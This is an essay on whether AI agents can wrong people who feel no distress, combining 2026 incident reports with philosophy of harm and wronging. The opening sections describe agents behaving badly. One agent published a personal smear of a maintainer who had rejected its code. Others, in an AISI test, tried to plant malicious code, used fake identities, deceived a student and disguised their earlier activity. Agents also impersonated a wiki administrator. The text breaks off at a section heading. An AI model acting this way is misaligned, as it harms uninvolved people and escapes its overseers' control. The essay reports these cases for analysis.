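# Can an AI agent wrong someone who feels no distress from its actions?

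## Which cases raise the question, and what do "harm" and "wrong" mean here?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own over many steps, such as posting, messaging or running code. During 2026, several such agents smeared, deceived or pressured people who had never asked to deal with them. Some of those people reported little or no distress afterwards, and others stopped the attempt before it did damage. Whether anyone still wronged them is a question in moral philosophy, and partly in law. Some views hold that a wrong requires a victim who ends up worse off, so a target who is not upset and loses nothing has little to complain about. Rival views hold that people owe one another certain kinds of treatment, such as honesty, and that anyone who withholds it wrongs the other person, whatever that person feels.

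### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is an unpaid maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language that is downloaded around 130 million times a month. Maintainers review code changes that outsiders propose and accept or decline them. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, an AI agent with its own account on the code-sharing site GitHub, proposed a small change to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model a personality and leave it to work across the internet, often unsupervised. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human can show that they understand it, and Shambaugh had written up this task as practice for beginners, so he closed the request.

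The agent answered with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh's character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) wrote that the agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. In the post, the agent attributed his decision to insecurity and accused him of prejudice against AI. It then linked to the post in the public discussion of the code. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

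"I can handle a blog post," Shambaugh wrote the next day. He found it funny, he added, to watch a young AI agent get angry. On Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, he thanked people for their support and said that the incident "doesn't bother me personally". He had not changed his mind a month later, when he gave an interview to a magazine for actuaries. As Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, reports it, Shambaugh had never been fearful at all, and put this down partly to the thick skin that a public-facing role requires. (An Ars Technica article about the case is no guide to what he said. The site admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations it attributed to him, and withdrew the piece.)

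Shambaugh said he could handle the attack, but in the same post he called terror "the appropriate emotional response". With that remark he was judging the event, which he described as an AI trying to bully its way into widely used software by attacking a person's reputation. His calm shows only how he was coping, so citing it as his verdict on the act misreads him.

Shambaugh feared mostly for other people. He asked how many would pay a blackmailer to keep an affair secret or to suppress a false accusation. He thought his own experience was a poor guide to how the next target would fare. When the attack appeared, he had already worked out that its author was software, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might turn up at his door. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports, and he had hours free that day to write a reply.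 "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote in the follow-up *Forensics and More Fallout*. He was a resilient target, meaning someone who suffers little from an act that would hurt many others.

The agent's operator, the person who set it up and let it run, came forward anonymously some days later. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator called the project a social experiment in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. The operator supervised it through messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment from a maintainer, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and said that the only guidance given after the bad reactions came in was "you should act more professional". (Read literally, one clause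 of the statement says that the operator did tell the agent how to respond, but the context suggests a missing "not".) Shambaugh noted that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole or leak private things. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines were added.

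Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

- **75%:** the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it.
- **20%:** the operator directed the attack, or saw it coming and approved it.
- **5%:** there was no autonomous agent, and a human wrote the piece or prompted a chatbot for it.

The activity log is the best evidence that the agent acted autonomously. The account worked for 59 hours without a break, and the attack came about eight hours in, with long posts following one another faster than a person could have researched and typed them. But the operator is anonymous, nobody can verify the statement, and the only logs are of what the agent did on GitHub. The operator could also have sent instructions at any point in those 59 hours. The programmer Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought that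 an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that a person could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

The percentages are therefore the judgement of one well-informed man, who was also the target of the attack. They matter mainly for deciding who is responsible for it. Shambaugh and everyone else read the same text whichever of the three explanations is correct.

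### The AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the British government that tests what advanced AI models can do, including how well they can attack computer systems. In July 2026 it was setting agents a security challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off, so as to see the models' full abilities. (The developer is whoever made the underlying model. AISI, which set the agents running, was the operator.)

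In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code.

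AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. The investigation found no real-world harm, though AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. In October, AISI (2026) stated more firmly that the incident had caused no real-world harm, and stressed that the people on the receiving end had no part in the evaluation.

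AISI was investigating its own mistake, so its account calls for some care, although it disclosed much that was unflattering and said it intended to have an outside group review the incident. It also gave reasons not to generalise. The test conditions were unusually permissive. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs where the intended solution was available. And AISI could not establish when the agent was treating its actions as real and when as part of a fictional exercise. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went further in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, objecting that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible.

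AISI's report credits a maintainer with catching the malicious code, but Reuters (2026) found that a student had raised the alarm. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old at the University of Texas at Dallas, had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects he could help with to improve his résumé. He spotted the code and posted a public warning. The agent replied from two accounts, one posing as an engineer in Germany, and argued in detail that he was wrong.

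Demir thought they were people. He told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his reading of the code with a chatbot and held firm, and the maintainer eventually agreed with him.

How the maintainer felt is unknown because Reuters could not reach them. This makes the AISI incident a less clear example than the matplotlib one. The attempt failed and an investigation found no damage, but the incident does not show that the target felt nothing. The only person on the receiving end who has spoken publicly had at least a moment of doubt about himself.

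### Harm, distress, wronging and dignitary harm

AISI found no harm. But an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on the same events which says that the system "caused harm by attempting to introduce malicious code" (*Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack*, 2026). The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the site warns against treating its contents as the OECD's official view, but many people use "harm" in the same way. AISI looked at the results of the attempt, while the OECD entry counts the attempt itself as harm. Two people could therefore agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether it involved harm, simply because they use the word differently.

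**Harm** is a setback to someone's interests or well-being. A cyclist who slips on ice and breaks a wrist has been harmed. Interests also include things a person can lose without noticing, such as money or a good name. An attempt that fails completely harms nobody under this definition, though it may put people in danger, which needs to be treated separately.

This matters for Shambaugh because a calm target may still have been harmed. He wondered whether a future employer's AI system would find the attack and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. If that happened, he might lose a job and never learn why. In his follow-up, *More Things Have Happened*, he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. This is only his impression, but it suggests that his reputation suffered with some readers even though his mood did not. He also lost hours of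 work to the reply, and Weiss judged that going public had come at a "tremendous cost to his privacy".

It is harder to say how much damage the post did, and Shambaugh's own descriptions vary. In February he called it defamatory. In March he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous, because the false parts were not seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He thought those true parts would discredit him only if the contributor he had turned away had been a person. The matplotlib case is therefore good evidence that a target can feel no distress, but much weaker evidence that a target can be unharmed, so an argument that needs a harmless case should not rely on it too heavily.

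**Distress** is harm that a person feels, such as fear, humiliation or worry. A patient who lies awake for a week worrying about a test result has been harmed, even if the result turns out to be clear and nothing else in her life has changed. Distress is one of many kinds of harm, but it gets more attention than the others in cases like these, probably because reporters can ask about it.

**Wronging** someone means violating a duty owed to that particular person, who then has a complaint of their own. If a man borrows money from a friend and refuses to pay it back, the friend can demand repayment and perhaps an apology. A neighbour who hears the story may think badly of the borrower, but the borrower owes the neighbour nothing. Likewise, saying that the attack on Shambaugh wronged him means both that the attack was wrong and that he in particular has a grievance.

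Someone can be harmed without being wronged. Ice can harm a cyclist, but it doesn't wrong anyone. A bakery that wins customers from an older one by baking better bread harms its rival but doesn't wrong it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can wrong a person without making that person worse off, which they call harmless wronging.

**Dignitary harm** is an injury to someone's standing as a person entitled to respect, whatever they feel about it. For example, a waiter asks the companion of a man in a wheelchair, "And what would he like?" Even if the man has heard this so often that he no longer minds, the waiter has treated him as someone who cannot speak for himself.

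The name "dignitary harm" is slightly awkward, because the definition requires neither pain nor loss. Whether it is a kind of harm depends on whether people have an interest in being respected. If they do, the attack on Shambaugh may have harmed him even if no reader had taken it seriously, and someone who believes that all wrongs involve harm can say that it wronged him. If they don't, that person has to find other damage, such as to his reputation or through lost time, or conclude that he was not wronged. Much of the disagreement between harm-based views and their rivals is about what counts as an interest. A broader definition makes it easier to find harm in every wrong, so the claim that wrongs require harm rules out less.

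### Three ways to feel no distress

"The target felt no distress" can describe quite different situations.

Sometimes the target doesn't know about the act. A third incident may be an example. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to an account quoted in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), on 26 May they began making some of their edits under the name of one of the site's administrators. The public heard about it only months later. If the administrator knew nothing in the meantime, their lack of distress came from missing information, not from any attitude towards the impersonation. Had they known, they might have laughed or been furious. They might also become distressed later, when they find out.

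Shambaugh, by contrast, read the attack, understood what had produced it and was unmoved, so he was at least reacting to the facts. But his reaction drew on his particular knowledge and preparation. He told Weiss that he had never worried about an unhinged person behind the post, because he knew there wasn't one. Another maintainer reading the same 1,100 words without that knowledge could reasonably have been frightened.

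A target can also prevent an act's consequences, as the maintainer did by refusing the malicious code. Most of those consequences would have fallen on third parties who use the software. But by the time the maintainer refused, the agent had already invented colleagues, lied to the maintainer about the code and publicly contradicted Demir under two false names. If lying to someone wrongs them, the agent had already committed a wrong, but if wrongs consist in damage, it had only attempted one.

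The same person can be in more than one of these positions. Demir helped stop the attack while believing he had caught a human hacker. He was shocked afterwards, when AISI told him he had been arguing with an AI agent.

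## Can a person be wronged without being harmed?

Suppose the wiki administrator whose name OpenAI's agents used had never found out, and nobody who saw the edits had thought less of the administrator. Most people would say the impersonation did no harm. Many would add that the agents, or whoever ran them, had no right to use the name. Whether both claims can be true depends partly on which account of harm is correct.

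### What a secret slander does to its victim

Under the usual counterfactual test, an event harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Stealing a bicycle harms its owner, who would otherwise still have it.

The counterfactual test gives an implausible result when something worse would otherwise have happened. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg imagine that the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, and that he would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would have been, so by this test the Joker has not harmed him. What Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, calls the temporal account instead compares people with how they were before. But it implies that a mother who drugs a recovering child so that he stays exactly as ill as he was does him no harm. Ben Bradley, whom Johansson and Risberg quote, has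 concluded that the concept of harm is too messy for serious ethics and should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone is to affect that person's well-being adversely, though they concede that this may be less illuminating than rival accounts.

*Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* (Bowen 2022) describes an airline attendant who refuses to let a passenger board because of a personal dislike. The plane crashes and everyone on it dies. The attendant wronged the passenger but saved her life, so this looks like a wrong without harm. But the Joker's attack on Batman would count as harmless by the same reasoning, so someone could reply that both stories only show that the test for harm is a bad one. Because the right test is disputed, a convincing case of harmless wronging has to be harmless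 by every plausible test.

Each of these tests also needs an account of what makes a person well or badly off, and the choice of account matters more than the choice of test. An example is a slander with as few consequences as possible. Ana is a retired teacher. At a dinner among strangers, a former colleague tells the lie that Ana used to steal from her pupils, and the guests believe it. None of them ever meets Ana or anyone else who knows her, and she dies years later without hearing of it.

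If well-being consists in how a life feels from the inside, the lie did not harm Ana, because no moment of her life felt any different. This view can still count real slanders as harmful, because a rumour that costs someone a job may make the following years feel worse, whether or not the victim learns why. Introduction to Ethics' *What is it to Harm Someone?* describes a similar effect in a teaching case about a secret affair, where the cheating partner may start to behave differently at home and the other may suffer from the change while blaming something else.

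If well-being consists in getting what one wants, whether Ana was harmed depends on what she wanted. She presumably wanted people not to think her a thief, and at that dinner people did think so, so her life went worse in one respect, although she never noticed. But desires change, and Asker's *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* examines the problem this creates for people who use the desire view to explain how someone can harm the dead. If Ana cared about her reputation at forty but had stopped caring by the time her colleague spoke, it is unclear whether her earlier desire should still count. And the same words would not harm a woman who had never cared what strangers thought.

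Other philosophers hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, whether the lie harmed Ana depends on whether a good name is one of those things. *Does Victimless Damage Exist?* (Cabezas, 2020) quotes Barbara Levenbook, who counted the destruction of a reputation among the acts that can harm a living person who never learns of them.

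Christopher Belshaw disagrees. He thinks people are harmed only when they change for the worse or when something stops them from changing for the better. A change in how other people relate to someone is not enough, so on his account Ana was not harmed at the dinner, because only the guests changed. Contrived cases aside, Belshaw therefore denies that slanders and betrayals harm victims who never discover them, and he denies that anyone can harm the dead by damaging their reputation. On his account, a slander that blocks a promotion could still harm the victim, since she misses out on something that would have improved her life.

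Belshaw's account fits the thought that nothing happened to Ana. It also implies that a man whose wife and friends secretly despise him is no worse off than one whose wife and friends love him, provided the two men are treated identically. Thomas Nagel used undiscovered betrayal to argue the opposite. He thought that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because the betrayal was already bad for them, not the other way around. The debate continues, and *Death does not harm the one who dies* rejects his view.

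The colleague could still be at fault even if the lie didn't harm Ana. Belshaw allows that such cases can be described in other ways, and wronging is an obvious candidate. If harm is as narrow as he thinks, then either people often wrong one another without doing harm, or much of what looks like wronging is not wronging at all.

### Cases built to contain no harm

The best-known example of a wrong without harm comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). He imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, using burglar's keys that don't damage the locks, and taking a nap in your bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free, hypoallergenic pyjamas, leaves everything clean, and is too light to wear out the mattress. You lose nothing, and if he keeps quiet you never learn that he was there.

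Ripstein explains the wrong by arguing that each person is sovereign over a certain sphere. He takes the word "sovereign" from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. Your home is yours in that you decide who uses it and for what. The napper had made that decision for you by the time he lay down, and nothing that happened afterwards could change that. Ripstein uses the case to argue against Mill's own harm principle, under which the state may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Most liberals would want the nap to be illegal for some reason other than harm.

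Someone who bases morality on harm can reasonably reply that people learn to condemn break-ins in a world where intruders steal things and frighten the occupants, and may simply carry that condemnation over to a story without those harms. There are also good grounds for a strict rule against entering other people's homes, since few intruders are as harmless as Ripstein's napper. On this view, the only thing wrong with the nap was that it broke a useful rule. It is harder on this view to explain why the complaint is yours in particular. If you discovered the nap years later, the napper would owe an apology to you, not to everyone who benefits from the rule.

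Gardner and Shute (2000), in *The Wrongness of Rape*, chose a much graver example because they thought it left less room for doubt. A man rapes a woman who is unconscious. She is not injured, has no memory of it and never finds out. He tells nobody, and as he leaves the house he is killed by a bus, which would have happened anyway. Gardner and Shute define harm as a change for the worse in someone's prospects, and in this case nobody's prospects change. They assume that an act does not become innocent because it is never discovered. If so, the man seriously wronged her, and the wrong did not depend on harm.

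Gardner and Shute add an argument that does not depend on anyone's reaction to this unusual case. Usually the victim does find out, and she may feel humiliated and lose her trust in other people. They take these to be reasonable responses to what the man did. But if the act were wrong only because of how she felt afterwards, she would have had nothing to feel violated about, and her distress would be a kind of mistake. Her distress is justified only if the man had already wronged her. It makes a bad act worse, but it cannot be all that was bad about it. In their view, the basic wrong was that he used a person as though she were a thing.

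One objection comes from research on trauma. Some of what victims go through is the nervous system's automatic response to a threat, not a judgement about the act. Like a bruise, this kind of injury needs no justification, so a person who thinks that harm made the act wrong need not call victims irrational. The objection works for automatic responses, but not for humiliation or loss of trust, which depend on what the victim thinks about the act. It also doesn't explain why the act is wrong in the case where the victim never wakes.

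The argument also falls short of Gardner and Shute's conclusion. It shows that the wrong comes before the distress, but not that it comes before every sort of harm, because someone who accepts the desire view or the list view can say that the woman was worse off from the moment of the attack. Nagel made a very similar point about betrayal. Gardner and Shute resist this move because they suspect that people who look for a hidden harm here will end up saying that the attack spoiled the woman, an old and ugly idea. But someone who holds the desire view needs to say only that she wanted nobody to do this to her.

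David Owens's *A Simple Theory of Promising* (2006) argues that people often want promises because they want authority over what others do, for its own sake. It rejects the assumption, shared by most philosophers, that people want promises because they want to know what others will do. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if an acquaintance stays away. He tells you that he would love to come, but that his doctor expects the side effects of a vaccine to keep him in bed for two days. That is better information than a mere statement of intent. Yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, your acquaintance is free to go to the party, though he may have to warn you. Had he promised to stay away, he would not be free to go, because the promise would have given you authority over whether he went.

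In a later book, Owens used this idea to explain what he calls bare wronging. Reviewing that book in *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, Taylor (2013) defines a bare wronging as a wrong that does not consist in acting against anyone's interests. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a spendthrift friend borrows money from you and promises to repay it. You never believed him, so he won't disappoint any expectation of yours if he doesn't. Suppose you also don't care about the money, or would even be better off without it. His promise is still enough to make sense of his repaying you, and he wrongs you if he breaks it. Breaking it doesn't damage your authority either, because you still have the right to insist on repayment or let him off.

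In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind deny that there are any bare wrongings of this kind. They think a promise strengthens a reason that already exists for doing something for the other person's sake. If there is no such reason, the promise has nothing to strengthen and doesn't bind. For example, Leo promises his model of HMS Beagle to Karen, who collects model ships. She then loses all interest in ships and would leave it to gather dust in her attic. If she demands it anyway, on a whim, Leo may ignore her. Likewise, a man who announces that he promises to count the blades of grass in his garden, while admitting that there is no point in it, is not bound to do it.

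The grass and ship examples support their view. Debts such as the spendthrift's loan are harder for them to explain, because few people would say that a debt lapses when the lender stops caring about it. They can reply that a lender nearly always has some reason to want the money, but then the case was not harmless. Of the three examples, the undiscovered assault is the strongest evidence for harmless wronging and the broken promise is the weakest.

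### Feinberg's harmless wrongdoing

Despite its title, Joel Feinberg's *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988) is mostly about acts that give nobody a grievance, rather than acts that wrong someone without harming them. Feinberg, writing on the limits of the criminal law, asks whether a state may punish people for such acts when many citizens think them immoral. One example is breaking a sexual taboo in private with a willing partner. Ribeiro (2018), in *A Pluralist Case for the Harm Principle*, gives the debate in its usual form, asking whether the law should interfere with choices that harm no one else but that people regard as wrong.

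The napper's case differs from the taboo-breakers'. You have a complaint against him, and his visit would have been innocent if you had invited him. When two consenting adults break a taboo in private, nobody has such a complaint or could make the act innocent by giving permission. A person can consistently think that the napper wronged you and that this sort of taboo-breaking is not wrong at all.

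Feinberg's use of "harm" adds to the confusion. In the passage Cabezas quotes, Feinberg describes a sense of the word in which harming someone is much the same as wronging them, by violating their rights without justification or excuse. "Harmless wronging" is close to a contradiction in that sense, but only because of how the word is defined, which doesn't tell us whether the napper wronged you.

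### Must every wrong touch an interest?

The most developed objection to the idea that a person can be wronged without being harmed comes from the interest theory of rights. According to this theory, someone has a right only if, and because, some aspect of their well-being matters enough to put another person under a duty. The theory explains well why a duty not to hit Ana is owed to Ana, since it exists for her sake, and why anyone who breaks it wrongs her in particular. But if rights exist to protect people's interests, it is hard to see how someone could violate a person's right without damaging any of that person's interests.

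Interest theorists can naturally reply that people have an interest in controlling what happens to their bodies, homes and belongings, and that the napper set back that interest whatever else he did. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, sets out this reply in a footnote and has some sympathy with it. Seana Shiffrin goes further and bases her account of harm itself on the will. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, she counts a condition as harmful if it is sufficiently foreign to the will of the person in it.

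With any broad definition of an interest, there is a danger that a theorist can find one behind every wrong, so that the theory explains nothing. In Healey's example, Sally claims that a man wrongs someone on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because this distant person has an interest in his not singing. Her reason has the right form but explains nothing, because nobody can see how the singing makes the other person's life go worse. Bowen similarly warns that it would be cheating to credit the airline passenger with an interest in not facing arbitrary discrimination if she has that interest only because others owe her fair treatment.

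So the interest has to be one that people could recognise without already knowing that the act is wrong. An interest in control over one's own home and body seems to meet this test. An old man may insist on running his own kitchen even though his daughter would run it better and he eats worse as a result. People lock diaries that contain nothing embarrassing. That people give up other goods for this control is decent evidence that it matters to them apart from any theory of rights. But this does not imply that the man singing the nursery rhyme wrongs anybody.

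So the reply saves the theory for trespass and assault, but it widens what the harm-based view counts as harm. If the napper harmed you by taking a decision that was yours, a harm need not affect how you feel, what you own or how your life goes afterwards. An interest theorist who says this can still hold that every wrong involves a harm, but he can no longer conclude that nobody wronged a person just because that person is calm and has lost nothing. When he judges what an AI agent did to someone who feels no distress, his position is now very close to Ripstein's.

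The reply works less well for promises. The spendthrift leaves your authority intact, so Owens can't say that he set it back. Owens instead proposes a normative interest, an interest in its being true that certain acts would wrong you. Healey objects that this is Sally's answer again, and that nobody has shown that a life goes better merely because a society recognises certain acts as wrongs, apart from the protection this brings. He also finds it implausible that, as Owens holds, normative interests create wrongs only where there is a suitable social convention, so that even rape, considered apart from the harm it does, is a wrong only against a background of convention. Bennett (2015), in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, adds that if it is good for people to have a practice of promising, that would explain why the practice exists, but not yet why a particular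 person should take a particular promise seriously.

Healey describes a more promising way for interests to matter. He points out that the difficulty depends on assuming that an act can wrong you only if that act itself sets back one of your interests. Interests could instead help determine which rules people may expect one another to follow. He illustrates this with Scanlon's theory, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Because of your interests in privacy and in running your own life, you could reasonably reject a principle that let strangers use your bed whenever they liked. You may therefore expect strangers not to use it, and one who does so anyway wrongs you, even if it makes no difference to you.

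Several writers explain how a person can be wronged without being harmed. Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, restates the interest theory so that a breach of duty need only be typically detrimental to the right-holder. Nieswandt (2016), in *Authority and Interest in the Theory of Right*, argues that interests justify the practice in which people have rights but are not part of the definition of a right. Taylor thinks that social practices could explain bare wrongings without appeal to normative interests. A practice has to be simple enough for everyone to learn and check, so it cannot make an exception for every odd situation, and following it will sometimes benefit no one.

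Bowen is not content with what is typical. He imagines assassination agencies that always send their killers out in pairs, so that if the first doesn't shoot, the second will. In that world it is perfectly normal for the victim to be no worse off for the first killer's shot, and the first killer still violates the victim's rights. Bowen would look instead at what could easily have happened, including a situation in which neither killer fires. His revision deals well with the killers and the airline attendant. It helps less with Ripstein's napper, who has taken such trouble over the pyjamas that nothing could easily have gone wrong. (Whether exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm is a separate dispute, and Bowen thinks that it is not.)

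Even the indirect approach leaves something unexplained. In *The Moral Magic Problem in Theories of Rights*, Fornaroli (2025) imagines a rich state that gives every citizen enough money at eighteen to live in comfort for life. Officials who withheld the money from one citizen would seem to wrong her. Yet morality doesn't require any state to give out such sums, so her interest in the money is not strong enough to explain the wrong. Fornaroli proposes that to wrong someone is to act with inadequate concern for them as a moral equal, which would explain why the wrongdoer owes an apology, but he is not sure this covers his own example. The napper also tests the proposal, because he shows concern for your allergies and your mattress but none for your say in the matter.

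I find the indirect approach the most convincing of these.

This view keeps the link between wrongs and what matters to people without having to invent an interest for every case. A strict harm theorist can still reject it and say that a breach that affects nobody's interests breaks a good rule but wrongs no one. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must also say that the woman in the undiscovered assault has no complaint herself.

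A theory of harmless wrongs also has to explain why some are more serious than others. Bowen notes that most theories make a right stronger the more harm its violation would do, which gives no sensible answer when the violation does none. The assault is far more serious than the nap, though neither involves harm of the usual kinds. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps that a person's body is more intimately connected to them than their bed is.

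### What experiments on "harmless" acts can show

All these arguments rely to some degree on readers agreeing that an act is both harmless and wrong. Psychologists have studied whether people actually think this way.

In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias published interviews with 360 people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. They compared adults with children, and richer people with poorer ones. The interviewers told short stories about offensive acts, written so that the acts would hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with it, and in another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of custom or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them morally, and how much a story bothered them predicted their verdicts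 better than whether they thought it hurt anyone.

However, people did not always see the stories as harmless. Haidt later reported in *The Righteous Mind* that in 38% of the 1,620 times people heard one, they claimed someone had been harmed.

In *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition*, Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) propose that people understand immorality through a template of someone who does wrong and someone who suffers from it. When no victim is apparent, they argue, people perceive one anyway. In the first of their five studies, participants saw victims in ostensibly harmless wrongs. In the next two, such acts brought ideas of harm to mind, and in the last two, they led people to perceive more suffering. The researchers concluded that people see harm in immoral acts automatically, rather than inventing it afterwards to justify their judgment.

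Haidt's best-known later example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, with no ill effects. People went on condemning the pair after they had run out of reasons. But in 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that many of those who condemned them did not believe the assurances that no harm would follow. Royzman has also criticised the rival theory, that moral judgement is a matter of spotting someone who harms and someone who suffers. In 2022, he and Samuel Borislow argued that people often recognise a deliberate harm and see nothing wrong in it.

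The most useful result for the philosophical question is that people do not readily accept a stipulation that an act is harmless. A reader who condemns Ripstein's napper may be picturing a frightened homeowner, even though the example stipulates that the nap does no harm. This weakens the reader's verdict as evidence that a person can be wronged without being harmed, and it helps harm theorists who suspect that the intuition carries over from ordinary burglaries. It is less of a problem for the argument that a victim's distress must be a response to something, because that argument starts from cases in which the harm is real and obvious.

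The experiments can't show that harmless wrongs do not exist. Gray and colleagues describe the victims in their studies as objectively absent, and if people see harm because they already think an act is wrong, then the harm they see is not what makes it wrong. Most of the acts studied, such as those involving the flag and the dead dog, are also the kind that interested Feinberg, in which no particular person is wronged. Asking whether an act has a victim is a poor way to separate harm from wronging, because "victim" can mean someone who suffered or someone whose rights another person violated. Ripstein's homeowner is a victim only in the second sense. A better test would describe Ripstein's case to people, check that they believed the nap had left the owner no worse off, and then ask whether the napper owed the owner an apology.

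## How can an insult, a smear or a deception wrong someone it leaves unmoved?

Ripstein's napper used somebody else's bed, but an insult doesn't use anything that belongs to its target, so an account based on people's control over their bodies, homes and belongings doesn't obviously cover it. After MJ Rathbun published its post, Shambaugh could still decide who entered his house and whether to reject the agent's code. Several philosophers nevertheless think words can wrong a person who shrugs them off, because of how the speaker treats that person by saying them. They disagree about what the bad treatment is, and so about which undistressed people have grounds for complaint.

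### Hampton on denying a person's value

The philosopher Jean Hampton wanted to explain what punishment is supposed to put right. Like Kant, she held that all human beings have equal value because they are human, and that nothing anyone does can lower it. But conduct can make a person look worth less, and Hampton called the resulting damage "moral injury".

Gero (2010), in *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*, reconstructs her reasoning using one of her own analogies, the Book of Kells, a medieval illuminated manuscript whose value makes some ways of handling it inappropriate. Someone who knowingly burns it denies, by doing so, that it has that value. A person's value likewise entitles them to certain treatment. Anyone who deliberately disregards this entitlement denies that value, and so makes the person appear to be worth less than they are.

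Hampton's main example is a white farmer's torture and murder of a black farmhand and his four sons. Gero changes the story so that the farmer merely spits on the men in front of other farmers and farmhands. Hampton defined harm broadly, to include damage to someone's body, state of mind, abilities, plans or resources, and the spitting may do very little of that. But it encourages everyone watching to think that these men count for less than other people, and it would do so even if the men felt only scorn for the farmer.

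Hampton's test is whether an act makes someone appear to be worth less than others. The target's composure doesn't affect the answer, but the presence of an audience might. If a man sneers at a photograph of his neighbour in an empty room, nobody ends up thinking less of the neighbour. Gero finds Hampton's idea of moral injury too dependent on consequences, and adds a stronger claim from Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes that an act wrongs a person by expressing the wrong attitude to that person's value, whatever happens next. By that standard the sneer wrongs the neighbour, which many people will find hard to believe.

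How an act gets its meaning also matters. Gero argues that social rules make spitting an insult, much as they make a nod mean yes. But *The Natural Meaning of Crime and Punishment* (2021) notes that Hampton also drew on what the philosopher H. P. Grice called natural meaning, the sense in which spots mean measles. An insult would then be something like a symptom of contempt, and whether software can insult anyone would depend largely on whether it can have contempt.

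### Darwall on the standing to make demands

Suppose a man on a train is standing on your foot. If you tell him that it hurts, you point out a reason for him to move, since pain is bad and he is well placed to stop it. A bystander would have the same reason to pull him off, and that reason would disappear if your foot were numb. You could instead tell him to get off your foot. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall uses a case like this to argue that a demand gives the man a different kind of reason, one that depends on your authority to make the demand. For Darwall, a person's dignity includes this authority, which people have over one another as equals.

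His test is whether someone treats the target as a person he must answer to. The result is the same if the target's foot is numb. It is also the same if the target is amused and lets it pass, because a person can have standing to complain without being obliged to. *Civil Recourse as Accountability* describes a similar feature of private law, which entitles the victim of a wrong to seek redress but doesn't require it. So we can't tell from Shambaugh's good humour whether he had a complaint to make.

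Darwall also separated two kinds of respect that are easily confused. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) applies his distinction to technology. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or work, and it can be earned and lost. Recognition respect means taking some fact about a person into account when deciding how to act, such as the fact that they are a person. A critic who calls a novel lifeless withholds appraisal respect from its author but wrongs nobody. People can fail to show recognition respect even when they mean well. In an example from the paper, someone guides a visually impaired person without asking first. The help may be useful, but the helper has made a decision that the other person could have made.

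This theory needs a limit on which demands count, or a vain man could demand that nobody ever criticise him. Because the authority is mutual, he would have to accept the same demand from everyone else, which hardly anyone could do. Mutuality helps less with harder cases, such as how much mockery a public figure must tolerate. For those, Darwall needs something like Scanlon's appeal to principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

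### Waldron and Hellman on rank

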